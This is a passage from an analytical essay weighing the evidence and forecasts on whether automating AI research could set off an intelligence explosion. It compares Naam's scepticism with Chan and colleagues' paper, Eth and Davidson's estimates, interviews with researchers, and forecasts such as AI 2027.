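Naam's figure and the 0.6 therefore conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold uplift to show that the loop falls short even with an exaggerated number. Their result is closer to an upper estimate of the loop's average strength over the period than to a best guess, and most of the other rows are near Naam's range.

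The bottom row also supports a strong reply to Naam, who thinks that a runaway rise to superintelligence would require a major conceptual breakthrough. Laboratories can change the share of their budget they spend on running AI, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months suggests they are doing so quickly. If AI labour reached half of research spending, the loop would be close to the threshold without any breakthrough.

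Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. If a project had 20 such tasks and nobody corrected mistakes, the chance of getting them all right would be about 5%. Naam notes that AI would have to link many tasks reliably to run the whole loop by itself.

This is good evidence against full automation in 2026, but self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full automation. People can correct the mistakes while AI's contribution to research grows. AI's research judgement may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Naam himself expects autonomous self-improvement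 eventually, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### The paper by Hinton, Bengio and others

Chan and colleagues published the most prominent recent case for taking an explosion seriously in September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work for Forethought.

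Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They accept, citing the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, that AI has not reached the threshold for one, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years.

For diminishing returns, they use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed the loop, progress would become ten times faster than its current pace in about a year and a half.

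The calculation assumes that software improvements take 4.5 months to double training efficiency the first time, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. If the first doubling took about 7.6 months, which matches the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use, they would take about 29 months.

Chan and colleagues' figures also give a value of 1.4 for λ, the exponent for how well researchers work in parallel, although economists usually assume that it is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would still happen, but later, after about 23 months.

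A lower *r* could prevent an explosion altogether. The 90% ranges for the three fields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of them *r* could be below 1, and the loop would then fade. Chan and colleagues, like Eth and Davidson, see reasons why the true value could be lower or higher than these estimates.

Chan and colleagues don't decide whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion. Like Whitfill and Wu, they can't tell whether research experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and they want more data.

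In an economic model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, an explosion is possible in principle if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset the drag from hard-to-automate tasks that still need people. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also explains this result.

The model cannot show whether automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress. The model includes both hardware and software, so it gives only indirect support for an explosion through software alone.

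The paper therefore describes a route to an explosion that fits the existing evidence, but each step depends on something nobody has measured well. This is enough to support its main recommendation, that governments should get much more information from AI companies and prepare before an explosion begins, but not to show that an explosion is likely.

### What 25 AI researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

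Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects. They agreed much less about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

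Company researchers see unpublished results, so they may know more. They may also be more likely to believe in an explosion because people who expect one choose to work at these companies. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

The sample also can't show how common any view is among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most declined or did not reply. They found many of the participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. People who had already thought a lot about the subject were probably more willing to talk about it.

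Participants heard a definition in which AI builds better AI, "faster and better than the last time", leading to exponential growth. Economists would call exponential growth steady growth, not an explosion. This makes the answers harder to interpret, because two people could accept the idea while expecting very different futures.

### Forecasts and their conditions

Few forecasts are about an intelligence explosion itself. Many predict when AI will be able to do AI research, which is a separate question from how fast progress would be afterwards.

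In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated for Forethought that there was a 30% to 60% chance of an explosion on fixed hardware. In a METR study that August, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, so a burst of spending on chips could also cause that speed-up.

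In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. After METR's assessment appeared, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads. According to thezvi, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

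| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | March 2025 | 30% to 60% chance of an explosion | AI can do all AI research, and people don't prevent it |
| Experts and superforecasters | August 2025 | Median chances of 20% and 8% that effective compute will grow three times as fast by 2029 | Includes growth in chips |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that can build its successor | Doesn't say how fast progress would be afterwards |
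| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Progress ten times faster within about 1.5 years | Starts at full automation, with *r* well above 1 and no other bottlenecks |
| Naam | September 2026 | No sudden explosion soon | Current data on the loop, and no major conceptual breakthrough |
| Benjamin Todd | After METR's assessment | Nearly full automation plausible by the end of 2027 | Anthropic's trend continues |

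The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Naam reports that its creators still say it is roughly the future they expect and that events have followed it more closely than they had expected. He disagrees. The scenario had AI able by July 2026 to complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 11 hours, while the comparable task length for OpenAI's own research tasks was about 15 minutes.

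Thezvi, by contrast, thinks METR's doubling puts the world several months ahead of the scenario. Naam is checking a prediction about the length of tasks, while thezvi is checking one about the speed of AI research. Naam says his comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's tasks differ from the coding tasks behind the forecast. Both observations can be true, because AI could speed up research a great deal by helping people with many short tasks. The scenario's later events depend on AI also learning to handle long projects without help.

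### Where the disagreements lie

Some of the dispute comes from missing data. The most useful numbers would be how much each more capable model adds to research effort, what share of research spending goes to running AI, and how large an experiment a new idea needs. Laboratories could publish the spending figures, but they have little reason to reveal them to competitors. With better numbers, Naam might agree with Chan and colleagues on how strong the loop is.

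People might still disagree about whether to call the measured speed-up recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the terms used since Good and finds that most were coined once and never reused. RSI has already begun by the loosest definition, which METR's note attributes to Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as requiring full autonomy, and says that it has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

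The answer also depends on how "explosion" is defined. If AI research ran ten times faster for two years and then returned to its old pace, Chan and colleagues' general definition would count this as an intelligence explosion, because about 20 years of advances would arrive in two, but Cunningham and colleagues would not, because AI capability would never become infinite.

Chan and colleagues also treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. This seems too strict. Eth and Davidson give an example of a loop that fades but still raises efficiency 30-fold in under a year, which would also compress years of progress into months.

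People who agree that a loop is above the threshold can still disagree about how fast progress would accelerate. World Commerce Review notes that a loop only slightly above it might take many decades to produce explosive growth. For example, with *r* at 1.02, β at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, progress would need about 65 years to become ten times faster, and any real technology would reach its limits long before then. With Chan and colleagues' values, the same change takes less than two years. Speed also depends on how long each turn of the loop takes, which Ord considers a neglected part of the problem.

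Nobody has good evidence about where growth would level off. Chan and colleagues agree with Eth and Davidson that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then. Naam expects superhuman AI in mathematics, programming and other fields where a machine can check the answers, but he doubts that broad superintelligence will soon follow.

How far algorithms can still improve could matter more than how strong the feedback loop is. If algorithmic efficiency could double only three more times, even a very strong loop would add only about 13.5 ECI points, less than the frontier gained between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Thirty doublings would add about 135 points, if the index is still meaningful that far beyond the models Epoch AI has tested.
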